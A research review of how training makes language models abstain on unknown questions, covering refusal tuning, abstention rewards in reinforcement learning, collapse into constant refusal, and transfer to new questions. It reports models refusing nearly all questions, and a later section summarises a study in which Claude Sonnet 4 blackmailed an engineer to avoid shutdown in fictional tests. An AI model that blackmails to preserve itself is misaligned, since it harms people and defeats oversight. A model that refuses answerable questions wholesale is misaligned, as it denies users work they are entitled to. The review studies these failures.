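Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. Zhou and colleagues used this setup to test refusal training when the questions stay the same but the prompt changes. They compared R-Tuning, which trains on questions alone, with in-context fine-tuning, which adds documents to the training prompts. The documents were always irrelevant in the version shown here. The model learned to answer when it already knew the answer and to say "I don't know" otherwise.

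The table gives refusal rates calculated from their results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Test prompt | Training | Refuses unknown | Refuses known | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | None | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4 points |
| | R-Tuning | 27.7% | 10.5% | 17.2 points |
| | With irrelevant documents | 16.9% | 3.9% | 12.9 points |
| Ten irrelevant documents added | None | 37.2% | 35.5% | 1.6 points |
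| | R-Tuning | 75.7% | 67.8% | 7.9 points |
| | With irrelevant documents | 58.1% | 27.0% | 31.1 points |

Irrelevant documents made the R-Tuned model refuse two-thirds of the questions it should have been able to answer. Its gap was 8 points, which is within the 95% margin of about 10 points. On the same prompts, the model trained with irrelevant documents had a gap of 31 points. When the prompts had no documents, that model's gap was less than half as large and no better than the R-Tuned model's. Both methods used the same training questions, so this is fairly good evidence that the effect of refusal training depends on the form of the prompt.

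Retrieved documents make models more likely to abstain, even without refusal tuning. *DeclineCraft* tests models on questions about Minecraft features added after their training. A single round of retrieval significantly increased correct abstention in 38 of 40 configurations. Letting the model request more documents then significantly reduced correct abstention in 30 of the 40.

Refusal training can also make a model worse at using helpful documents. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models one document containing the answer and nine irrelevant ones, the untuned Qwen model answered every question and got 86% right. The R-Tuned model refused 7% and got 79% of all questions right. The model trained with irrelevant documents refused 23% and got 64% of all questions right, apparently because it had learned to ignore the documents' contents.

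### Comparing the supervised methods

The gaps below come from tests of different difficulty, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They also reflect any ability the model had before refusal training. Only the ParaRel experiment held out whole relations.

| Method | Models | What was new in the test | Refusal gap | Did the wording change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning with refusals as targets (Zhang and colleagues) | LLaMA 13B | Relations | 46 points, down from 67 on trained relations | Only the question template |
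| Refusal tuning on errors unrelated to the subject (Cheang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | Questions from the same relations | 52.5 points, but −1.5 for errors based on associations with the subject | No |
| Recall Rewrite (*Stick to What You Know*) | Qwen3 4B | Questions and reasons for having no answer | 42, 40 and 32 points | Yes |
| Replacing influential answers (Luo and colleagues) | OLMo 2, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 | Questions and some reasons for having no answer | Unknown, because the published scores are averages over datasets | Yes |
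| Fine-tuning to refuse a topic (Vasisht and colleagues) | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral | Questions about narrower concepts, some of them covered in training | 49 points, for instructed refusal | Yes |
| R-Tuning (Zhou and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | Irrelevant documents added | 8 points, down from 17 without documents | Yes, through the added documents |
| Training with irrelevant documents (Zhou and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | Documents removed | 13 points, down from 31 with documents | Yes, through the missing documents |

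## Reinforcement learning and the reward for abstaining

Supervised fine-tuning needs a list of questions that the model should answer with "I don't know", and the list goes out of date during training. Reinforcement learning does not need one, because a grader can mark each reply as right, wrong or an abstention. The scores for these outcomes determine how sure the model should be before it answers.

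### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns r and a wrong answer costs c. If the model's chance of being right is p, an answer earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than r only if

p > (r + c)/(1 + c).

With r = 0.1 and c = 0, the threshold is 0.1, so the model should answer even if it expects to be wrong 85% of the time. With r = 0 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.5. If only right answers earn a reward (r = 0 and c = 0), the threshold is zero and guessing is never worse than abstaining.

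The rule could apply to any relation, because it depends only on p. But a model that learned it from birthplace questions would need an estimate of p that also works for questions about chief executives. Training might instead teach the model something narrower that earns the same reward on birthplace questions.

Other rewards depend on a label that marks each question as answerable or unanswerable. If the reward penalises abstention on every answerable question, the model does better to guess the birthplace of any real person, however obscure, than to abstain. Such a reward encourages the model to recognise unanswerable questions, but not to recognise when it doesn't know an answer.

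### Rewarding only right answers

Reinforcement learning for maths and coding often rewards right answers and gives wrong answers and abstentions the same lower reward, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at zero. Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench to test whether this training affects abstention, measuring recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstains.

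Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of open models with a published checkpoint for each stage of training. Starting from a Llama 3.1 base model, the developers applied supervised fine-tuning, then preference training on better and worse replies, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Abstention recall mostly rose during the first two stages and fell after the third. On questions with missing context, however, recall had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions.

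They also compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models' recall was 24% lower on average, and it was lower even on maths and science, where their training had made them more accurate. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason at greater length raised its accuracy further, but its recall stayed the same or fell. However, both reasoning models learned from written reasoning through supervised fine-tuning, so the Tülu comparison is better evidence about reinforcement learning.

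These models are old, and no similar stage-by-stage test seems to exist for current ones. Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra had gaps of only about 11 points on the Arctic questions described earlier, so newer models still have trouble choosing when to abstain. Those results can't show which stage of training causes the trouble.

### Rewarding abstention on unanswerable questions

*Abstain-R1* uses a reward based on labels. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. On an unanswerable question, an abstention earns 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing, and any other reply earns 0. Correct formatting earns a further point on both kinds of question, so it doesn't affect the choice between answering and abstaining.

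Suppose the model thinks there is a probability u that a question is unanswerable, and expects to earn ρ for abstaining if it is. If p is its chance of being right on an answerable question, abstaining pays when

u > (1 + p)/(1 + p + ρ).

Even if its guess is certain to be wrong (p = 0), the model should abstain only when u is above 0.5, or above 0.77 if it can't explain the problem. This reward therefore favors making up a name when the model is asked who runs a real but obscure company. The model should decline to name the head of Dalete Systems only if it suspects that the company doesn't exist.

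The starting model was Qwen2.5 3B. The supervised stage used 4,600 examples from twelve AbstentionBench datasets, with target replies written by DeepSeek-V3. The reinforcement learning stage used SUM, a set of maths problems in answerable and unanswerable versions. The main test, Abstain-Test, is close to the training data because it draws on the same twelve datasets and on held-out SUM problems.

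| Version, tested on Abstain-Test | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Refusal gap | Right on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.4% | 18.8% | −9.4 points | 48.8% |
| Untrained, with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 36.0 points | 50.4% |
| Supervised stage only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 34.6 points | 55.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 12.5% | 52.6 points | 53.3% |
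| Both stages | 68.1% | 20.4% | 47.7 points | 57.2% |
| Supervised training on both sets of questions | 78.4% | 24.1% | 54.3 points | 47.1% |

After the supervised stage, reinforcement learning widened the gap by 13 points. It wasn't necessary for a large gap, since supervised training on both sets of questions produced the largest one, but it led the model to answer more of the answerable questions correctly. Without the supervised stage, the model abstained well but correctly explained the problem for only 8.5% of unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% after both stages.

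The version trained with reinforcement learning alone is also a useful test of transfer, because it was trained only on maths problems. The published averages for each domain imply that about a third of Abstain-Test is maths. Even if this version abstained on every unanswerable maths problem, it must have abstained on about 48% of the other unanswerable questions to reach 65.1% overall. By the same reasoning, it abstained on at most 19% of the other answerable questions. Outside maths, its abstention rate was therefore at least 29 points higher on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, whereas the untrained model's was about 15 points lower.

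That is substantial transfer from maths to other subjects, though part of it may have a simple explanation. Every test prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it found the question unanswerable, and five examples in the prompt were enough to raise the untrained model's gap to 36 points. Training may have taught the model to follow an instruction it had mostly ignored. Wang and colleagues found that abstention disappeared when the instruction was removed, which is a reason to test the trained model without one.

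Results on more distant questions are mixed. In Abstain-QA, which was not used in training, the gap rose from 27 to 49 points on PopQA, a set of factual questions like those in this report. It rose only from 10 to 12 points on MMLU and from 4 to 7 on Carnatic music, and changes that small could be chance. On SelfAware, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but *Abstain-R1* gives no rate for the answerable questions, so the refusal gap is unknown. It also tests the supervised-only version on Abstain-Test alone, so it does not show how much each stage contributed to the results on more distant questions.

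World knowledge was a weak point even on Abstain-Test. Abstention rose from 20.5% to 58.5% on unanswerable world-knowledge questions, but also from 21.5% to 39.0% on answerable ones. Some of those extra abstentions on answerable questions may have been sensible, but the reward penalised all of them.

### Rewarding abstention by outcome

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a reward that needs no such labels. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering earns more than abstaining on average only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. They trained models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. The table gives the results when the models had to answer from memory.

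| Model | Test | Coverage before | Coverage after | Accuracy on answered before | Accuracy on answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | CRAG | 84.6% | 55.0% | 47.4% | 70.4% |
| | Natural Questions | 93.1% | 74.7% | 47.2% | 58.6% |
| | HotpotQA | 87.9% | 52.1% | 38.7% | 63.7% |
| | MuSiQue | 75.2% | 24.2% | 14.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CRAG | 78.7% | 33.6% | 38.9% | 74.1% |
| | Natural Questions | 87.8% | 48.5% | 31.5% | 48.5% |
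| | HotpotQA | 85.3% | 35.2% | 28.8% | 63.9% |
| | MuSiQue | 84.6% | 8.9% | 9.3% | 40.4% |

Both models became more selective on every dataset, including the three they hadn't trained on. On Natural Questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9% of all questions, while its right answers stayed at about 44%. This is good evidence that abstention can carry over to new collections of factual questions, although the datasets probably share many of the same relations.

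The threshold carried over less well. A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right, and answered only when that chance was above 0.5, would get more than half of its answers right on any dataset. Both models fell well short of this on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, and Qwen fell slightly short on Natural Questions. In each of these cases, the model would have earned more reward by abstaining every time.

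Wei and colleagues also tested the trained model on the school maths problems in GSM8K. It abstained on 2.7% of them and got 84.6% right. After R-Tuning on the same CRAG questions, a model abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right. The contrast favours reinforcement learning, but supervised tuning doesn't have to do this much damage, since the model in *Stick to What You Know* refused none of its maths problems. TruthRL's result is stronger evidence that the model didn't learn to abstain needlessly on maths than that it learned to abstain on problems it would get wrong, because it still gave wrong answers to 12.7% of them, compared with 16.3% before training.

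*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test of transfer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 656 answerable CRAG questions and tested them on all of AbstentionBench, which includes questions that are unanswerable because of false premises, missing context and other problems absent from the training questions.

This method adjusts the TruthRL reward according to how hard each question currently is for the model. The model writes eight replies to a question, and p̂ is the share of its attempted answers that are right. Training adds 1 − 2p̂ to the learning signal for each abstention, which ranges from +1 when every attempt is wrong to −1 when every attempt is right.

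The adjustment improved little on the fixed reward. It had a higher abstention F1 on 17 of 31 subsets, and tossing a coin for each subset would favor it on 17 or more about 36% of the time. Each result comes from a single training run. The same small Llama model judged the replies in both training and testing, so the trained models may have learned to give replies that judge favors. These comparisons between training methods also don't show how much either method added to the original model's abstention.

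On questions with no known answer, the 8-billion-parameter model had a higher F1 than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, two commercial models since replaced by newer ones. This doesn't mean it was more accurate, and the commercial models were better at answering questions, especially about recent events.

### Collapse into constant refusal

The reward formula describes the best policy, but training doesn't always find it. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to search Wikipedia and then either answer a question or reply "not enough information". They set the reward at 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining.

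| Training | Reward for abstaining | Abstains | Right, of all questions | Accuracy on answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | – |
| | 0.2 | 92.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised search training, then reinforcement learning | 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| | 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| | 0.8 | 44.1% | 42.6% | 74.7% |

A reward of 0.05 sets the threshold at 0.05, so a model that can get half of the questions right should rarely abstain. It abstained on nearly everything instead. A likely reason is the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which TruthRL and Abstain-R1 also use. GRPO draws several replies to the same question and gives each one an advantage,

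Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four replies are wrong and earn 0, and four are abstentions and earn 0.05. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.025, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. An abstention reward of 0.95 would give the same advantages. If abstaining earned 0, all eight replies would score the same and the model would learn nothing from the group.

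This would explain the jump between 0 and 0.05. A model that hasn't yet learned to search produces many groups without a right answer, and any positive reward for abstaining then makes it look much better than trying. Once the model abstains nearly all the time, it has little chance to learn that searching works. Supervised practice on 5,000 search examples gave the model some right answers to learn from, and the same reward of 0.2 then led to 23.9% abstention instead of 92.1%.

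Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyse a similar collapse when errors carry a penalty. In their simplified model, the system answers with probability a, which depends on an adjustable number v through a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). If abstaining earns 0 and an error costs c, the reward changes v at a rate of

a(1 − a)[(1 + c)p − c].

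The bracket is positive when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, so v should rise for questions the model is likely enough to get right and fall for the rest. But if v is partly shared between questions and answering has a lower reward than abstaining on average, training can lower v for all of them. The factor a(1 − a) approaches zero as a does, falling from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to about 0.01 at a = 0.01, so a model that rarely answers learns very slowly to answer again.

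Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which ought to prevent this collapse, but Che and colleagues show that the pull of the usual penalty contains the same factor a(1 − a), so it fades at the same rate. The average reward also rises towards zero as the model stops making mistakes, so the collapse looks like progress on a training chart.

They also found that GRPO can change the confidence threshold for answering. When a group contains one answer and G − 1 abstentions, the answer's advantage is +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. The effective threshold is then 0.5, even with an error penalty of 4.5, which should have set it at 0.82.

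The proofs don't cover an ordinary language model, in which the same weights produce both answers and refusals. But Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which within ten training steps stopped answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model later recovered, as the theory predicts can happen.

One way to avoid the collapse is to make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues estimated the model's success rate p on each training question and set the reward at 1 − p^γ, then adjusted it during training if the model abstained too much or too little. With γ = 0.2, before any adjustment, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when p is below about 0.25. The model with supervised search practice abstained on 19.2% of questions, got 52.9% of all questions right and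 had an accuracy of 66.2% on those it answered. It abstained less than the model with a fixed reward of 0.2 and was more accurate, both overall and on the questions it answered.

Che and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the model always answers and also reports a confidence q. It receives a reward for being right, plus 1 − (y − q)² for the report, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The expected score for the report is highest when q equals p. The developer then withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, so the model never has the option to abstain during training.

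The search experiment also tried supervised fine-tuning on its own. When 10%, 20% or 30% of the training examples ended in an abstention, the model abstained on 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of test questions, so adding more abstentions made little difference. A stronger model had written these examples, so they may have matched the stronger model's gaps in knowledge instead of those of the model in training. With 10% abstentions in training, the share of right answers fell only from 53.0% to 52.5%, so the model probably abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

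### Better abstention or better answers?

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's answers, and a higher score may come from that instead of from better abstention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects. If a model answers a share k of the questions, its error rate on them is

e/k − g − d(1 − k)/k,

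where e is the original model's error rate on all questions. The term g is the net share of answered questions that training changed from wrong to right, and d is the share of abstentions on questions the original model got wrong. If e = 0.5, k = 0.7 and d = 0.85, the error rate is 35% when g = 0 and 30% when g = 0.05.

They compared TruthRL with a filter that withheld the original model's least confident answers until its coverage matched TruthRL's. The filter measured confidence by how much several sampled answers differed in meaning. Averaged over three models and three datasets, d was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the filter. TruthRL had a lower error rate (26.9% versus 31.3%) because it gave better answers, with g averaging about 5%.

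So reinforcement learning may have taught these models to use a signal they already had, without making it more accurate. This fits the general-skill view, in which the signal exists before abstention training. At the same coverage, R-Tuning had an error rate of 29.0%, compared with 23.6% for the filter.

The size of the abstention reward also had surprisingly little effect on coverage. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should give TruthRL thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but coverage varied by less than 5 points between them in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage rose from 38.2% to 45.5% as the reward increased, although it should have fallen.

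GRPO's scaling may explain this too. When a group contains only two kinds of reply, the size of the gap between their rewards cancels out, as in the example with wrong answers and abstentions. The exact reward for abstaining then matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. But the effect may depend on the setup, since Wei and colleagues found that abstention on CRAG rose from 15.4% to 33.7% over the same range of rewards when the model was given retrieved documents.

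A filter's threshold can also fail to transfer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to judge Qwen3 14B's answers to TriviaQA questions. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, this component raised coverage on new TriviaQA questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate on answered questions from 23.0% to 14.5%. On Natural Questions, it still beat the confidence-based filter but scored worse than always abstaining would have. Its confidence estimates, learned from TriviaQA, were evidently too high for the new dataset.

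Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on a confidence threshold in the prompt. This training produced no consistent gains, even on TriviaQA, but it used only 504 questions, so the result is weak evidence against the method.

### Model families under the same reward

The TruthRL experiments allow a fair comparison between some model families, because the recipe and the tests match. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained three models with the standard reward and got these results:

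| Model | Test | Coverage | Error rate on answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 50.6% | 40.5% |
| | PopQA | 19.7% | 29.1% |
| | TriviaQA | 72.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Natural Questions | 50.5% | 37.3% |
| | PopQA | 20.1% | 31.5% |
| | TriviaQA | 78.1% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| | PopQA | 43.4% | 27.9% |
| | TriviaQA | 90.1% | 10.8% |

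Llama answered far more questions than either Qwen model on every test, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. The simplest explanation is that it has learned more of these facts. Before training in Wei and colleagues' experiment, it got 43.9% of Natural Questions right, compared with 27.7% for Qwen2.5. We would therefore expect Llama to answer more questions even if both models used the same rule for abstaining, so its higher coverage is not a sign that it guesses more readily.

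R-Tuning, the supervised method in that experiment, produced a larger difference between model families. After training on CRAG, Qwen2.5 abstained on 75.7% of Natural Questions and Llama on 31.6%. Although Llama abstained more often than before, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 47.2% to 37.9%. With TruthRL instead, that accuracy rose to 58.6%.

Evidence about model size is much weaker. *Abstain-R1* compares its trained 3-billion-parameter model with larger models that did not have that training, including DeepSeek-R1. The small model abstained on 68.1% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test, compared with 52.2% for DeepSeek-R1. This shows that targeted training can matter more than size, but not whether the same training would transfer better in a larger model. The search-agent study and Terven and colleagues' experiment can't show this either, because each used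 only one model, and their tasks and rewards differed.

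## What uneven transfer shows about shallow and deep learning

In most experiments so far, trained abstention carried over only partly to new kinds of questions. Whether this means the training was shallow depends on the definition of "shallow."

### Three meanings of "deep"

People who call a learned behaviour deep may mean that it is broad, that it works by the right mechanism, or that it is durable. Abstention is broad if it covers many relations, entity types and wordings. It works by the right mechanism if it depends on an internal signal that the model lacks the answer. It is durable if it persists under pressure from users and after further training.

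A behaviour can transfer broadly even when the mechanism behind it is wrong. A model that declines to answer whenever it doesn't recognise the name in a question will do so for people, companies and stars, but it will still guess when asked for a fact it never learned about a famous person.

Learning the right mechanism doesn't guarantee that abstention will transfer broadly either. The fine-tuned model in *You Only Pass Once* ranked the questions in new datasets well, but its threshold didn't suit those questions, so its replies were less accurate than they could have been.

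Durability is also a separate property. Constant refusal like the search agent's can be hard to undo and applies to every relation, but it does not depend on what the model knows.

Conversely, later training can weaken abstention that is based on a good signal, for instance by rewarding only right answers. This may have happened to Tülu 3.

### The argument from failed transfer

The usual case for calling abstention training shallow is about mechanism, but the evidence for it is about breadth:

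1. A model trained to abstain on some relations abstains poorly on others.
2. A model that had learned to track its own ignorance would abstain well on all of them.
3. So the model learned a surface pattern.

The opening claim is often true, but "abstains poorly" covers several different results. On held-out ParaRel relations, LLaMA-13B did worse because it declined questions it could have answered. A model that had simply failed to recognise that "I don't know" could apply to the new questions would instead have answered questions it should have declined.

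The second claim is the weakest, because it assumes that the signal of ignorance is equally good for every relation. A model can apply one general rule everywhere and still do badly where the signal is poor. If D is again the distance between known and unknown questions in standard deviations, the largest refusal gap that any threshold can produce is

2Φ(D/2) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 2, the limit is 68 points. With D = 1 it is 38, and with D = 0.5 it is 20. A model that used its signal perfectly on three such relations would look like a model whose skill had mostly failed to transfer from the first relation to the last.

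Differences of this size do occur. A signal's D equals √2 · z(AUROC), where z is the inverse of Φ. The signal that Du and Hu found for impossible maths problems had an AUROC of about 0.99 for division by zero and 0.77 for undefined trigonometric values, which correspond to limits of roughly 90 and 40 points. A model could therefore have a single, general habit of following this signal and still miss many of the undefined values.

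Anyone who wants to believe in a general skill can use this defence to explain any failure, by supposing that the signal was weak there. The explanation is useful only if someone measures the signal separately from the abstentions. *You Only Pass Once* did this for passages with missing information, and found that a fixed direction inside the model did better on new datasets than light fine-tuning of the weights. Some of that difference came from thresholds, but a weak signal can't explain it.

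Even then, it doesn't follow that the fine-tuned model learned a surface pattern. It might have learned to use the signal only for questions like those in its training data. In that case, the developer may only need to add examples from more kinds of question. If the model does rely on a surface cue, the developer has to break the link between that cue and abstention.

### When success misleads

Good transfer doesn't prove that the learning was deep, either. A model that learned only to decline questions about unfamiliar names could do well on held-out relations if the questions it couldn't answer were mostly about obscure subjects. Tests with invented names, such as SyntHal, can't expose this rule, because every subject in them is unfamiliar.

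"This name looks unfamiliar" may not be a shallow cue, because unfamiliarity isn't a feature of the text in the way that an instruction or an answer option is. The same name can be familiar to one model and new to another, so the cue carries information about what each model has learned. But it tracks only ignorance of the entity, which is just part of what the model needs to know. I wouldn't expect the words "shallow" and "deep" to settle such a case. Describing which unknown questions the rule catches and which it misses is more useful.

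A change in how often a model refuses overall can also look like transfer. Measuring the refusal gap guards against the simplest form of this mistake, but it can still mislead when a change only moves a badly placed threshold to a better position, as Recall Rewrite did on invented concepts.

### A parallel from consistency training

A similar problem arises in research on misleading hints. Language models often change a correct answer when the prompt includes a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without the hint. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four ways of doing this on the same data.

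BCT fine-tunes the model on prompts with hints, using its own answers to the same prompts without hints as targets. ACT trains the model's internal activations on the hinted prompts to resemble those on the plain prompts, and AttCT does the same for its attention patterns. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to train the model to choose the letter suggested by the hint about as often with the hint as without it.

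The training set had 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The test used new questions and six types of hint, five of which were absent from training. The new types included a planted earlier answer, a distracting argument and worked examples with wrong labels. The table shows how often a wrong hint made the model switch to the suggested option on questions it had answered correctly without a hint.

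| Training | Gemma 2 2B, trained hint | Gemma 2 2B, five new types | Llama 3.1 8B, trained hint | Llama 3.1 8B, five new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Every method worked on the trained hint but worked less well on the new types. BCT removed about three-quarters of Gemma's errors on the trained hint but less than a quarter of those on the new types. On Llama, its average effect on the new types was zero.

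That average hides two opposite changes. After BCT, Llama followed a planted earlier answer less often (58.0% of the time, down from 75.1%) but followed a distracting argument much more often (74.3%, up from 50.9%). Pooling the held-out relations in an abstention study could hide similar changes.

RMCT seems to have transferred best, but part of its success on Gemma came from a general shift towards answer D, which the trained model chose on 54% of questions when given no hint. A model that favours D will often not follow a hint that points to B, whether or not it has learned anything about hints. Gupta and colleagues therefore adjusted the original model's letter preferences to match the trained model's and used the adjusted model as a new baseline. Against that baseline, RMCT reduced how often the model followed new hints by 18.9 points and BCT by 16.4, so most of RMCT's advantage disappeared.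 On Llama, RMCT kept a clear lead, with a reduction of 19.4 points compared with at most 6.9 for the other methods.

They also ran a control that trained Gemma on the same target answers with no hints in the prompts. This produced two-thirds of BCT's improvement on the trained hint, but the same training made Llama follow hints more. Few abstention studies include a comparable control. One exception is the study by Kang and colleagues, which trained a model to say "I don't know" to random questions.

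#### Resisting hints or judging them

How broadly the training transferred was a poor guide to what the models had learned, and a test with correct hints was more informative. A model that could judge hints would resist the wrong ones and still benefit from the right ones. After consistency training, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, even on the same questions. When the hint came before the answer options, the difference between the two drops in influence ranged from −2 to 7 points across the methods.

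The training objective explains much of this, because a model can satisfy it fully by ignoring hints, and about 80% of the hints in training were wrong anyway. Gupta and colleagues tried to fix the problem by building BCT targets that took account of whether the hint was correct, but the effect on wrong hints mostly shrank along with the loss on correct ones. They cite a study by Qian Wang and colleagues that seems to have done better. It used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, with hints that were right half the time, and its models kept their performance when the hint was right.

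The equivalent mistake in abstention training is to measure only whether the model declines unknown questions. Answerable questions correspond to the correct hints, and the refusal gap corresponds to selectivity. One important difference is that a model can't fit a well-built refusal-tuning set by declining everything, because the set also contains questions with ordinary answers. Abstention training therefore pushes the model more strongly to tell the two kinds of question apart, and failures of selectivity are harder to attribute to the training objective.

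#### What changed inside the models

The same study suggests that "surface pattern" may be the wrong description even for behaviour that transfers badly. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry a hint's influence to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to the values they had on the plain prompt, which corrected 60 to 91% of the errors that remained after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%, so the hint was still influencing answers through the identified heads. For ACT and AttCT, most of the change was in earlier layers, and on Gemma the heads' attention to the trained hint fell by about a fifth on the items that training had fixed.

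So the training apparently weakened an existing mechanism instead of replacing it or adding a memorised exception. The size of this effect depended on where the hint appeared. In one comparison on Llama, limited to hints that were initially about equally persuasive, ACT removed 82% of the errors when the hint came before the answer options but only 17% when it came after them. Every training hint had come first. Varying the hint's position in training made BCT effective against hints at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it also halved the benefit for hints at the front.

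The durability test was another 125 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instruction data for each model. The Gemma models lost between 19 and 45% of their improvement, but the original model also became more prone to follow hints after the same fine-tuning. With this increase subtracted, no Gemma method showed a loss distinguishable from zero. The raw losses alone are therefore not good evidence that the change was fragile or superficial. A claim that abstention "wears off" needs the same control, since later fine-tuning could encourage guessing in any model.

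The parallel is limited because both models are small and old, and they gave single-letter answers without written reasoning. The methods also differed in their settings as well as their objectives, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Only 14 of the 27 predictions the researchers wrote down beforehand came true, which suggests that intuitions about transfer, including those in this section, deserve little trust.

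### Training on cases and training on reasons

Research on the character of AI models offers broader evidence and a possible remedy. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three such tests.

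The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, although every training example showed the right choice. They then generated new replies in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation. Training on those replies cut the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

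One dataset of only 3 million tokens showed users facing ethical dilemmas and the assistant advising them. Although it looked quite different from the tests, training on it worked as well on the fictional dilemmas as training on the much larger set of similar cases. It also did best on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on the similar cases improved results on the original test but did not reduce misalignment on held-out audit measures, so a developer who watched only the original test would have thought the problem was solved.

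Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. As the last step in preparing the advice, they had Claude rewrite each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. In an ablation that skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. The unusual setting of the examples evidently wasn't enough, and the content of the replies mattered a great deal. This supports their conclusion, but rewriting could have improved the replies in many ways at once, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

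Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of constitution training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Of the three meanings above, these results support breadth and some durability, but they provide little evidence about mechanism. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of the methods work.

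#### How general is the lesson?

Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is more pessimistic about the field as a whole. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an informed judgement, not an experimental result, but it comes from the company that reported the successes.

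OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in closely related settings. Those effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and they didn't extend to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. Documents about well-behaved AI made no substantial difference on those tests either.

By contrast, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods carried over to a held-out benchmark, multi-turn audits and larger models. Because these methods were the best from a search guided by benchmarks, they are better evidence that such transfer is possible than that it is typical.

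Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about the values their developer intended, then put them through identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. Birthplace questions answered with "I don't know" also fit more than one rule, and the rule a model learns from them may depend on its earlier training.

#### From ethics to ignorance

How much of this applies to abstention? In the blackmail dilemma, the model has all the information it needs. It can read in the prompt that the engineer is having an affair, and its pretraining data included many statements that blackmail is wrong. A principle helps it connect the two.

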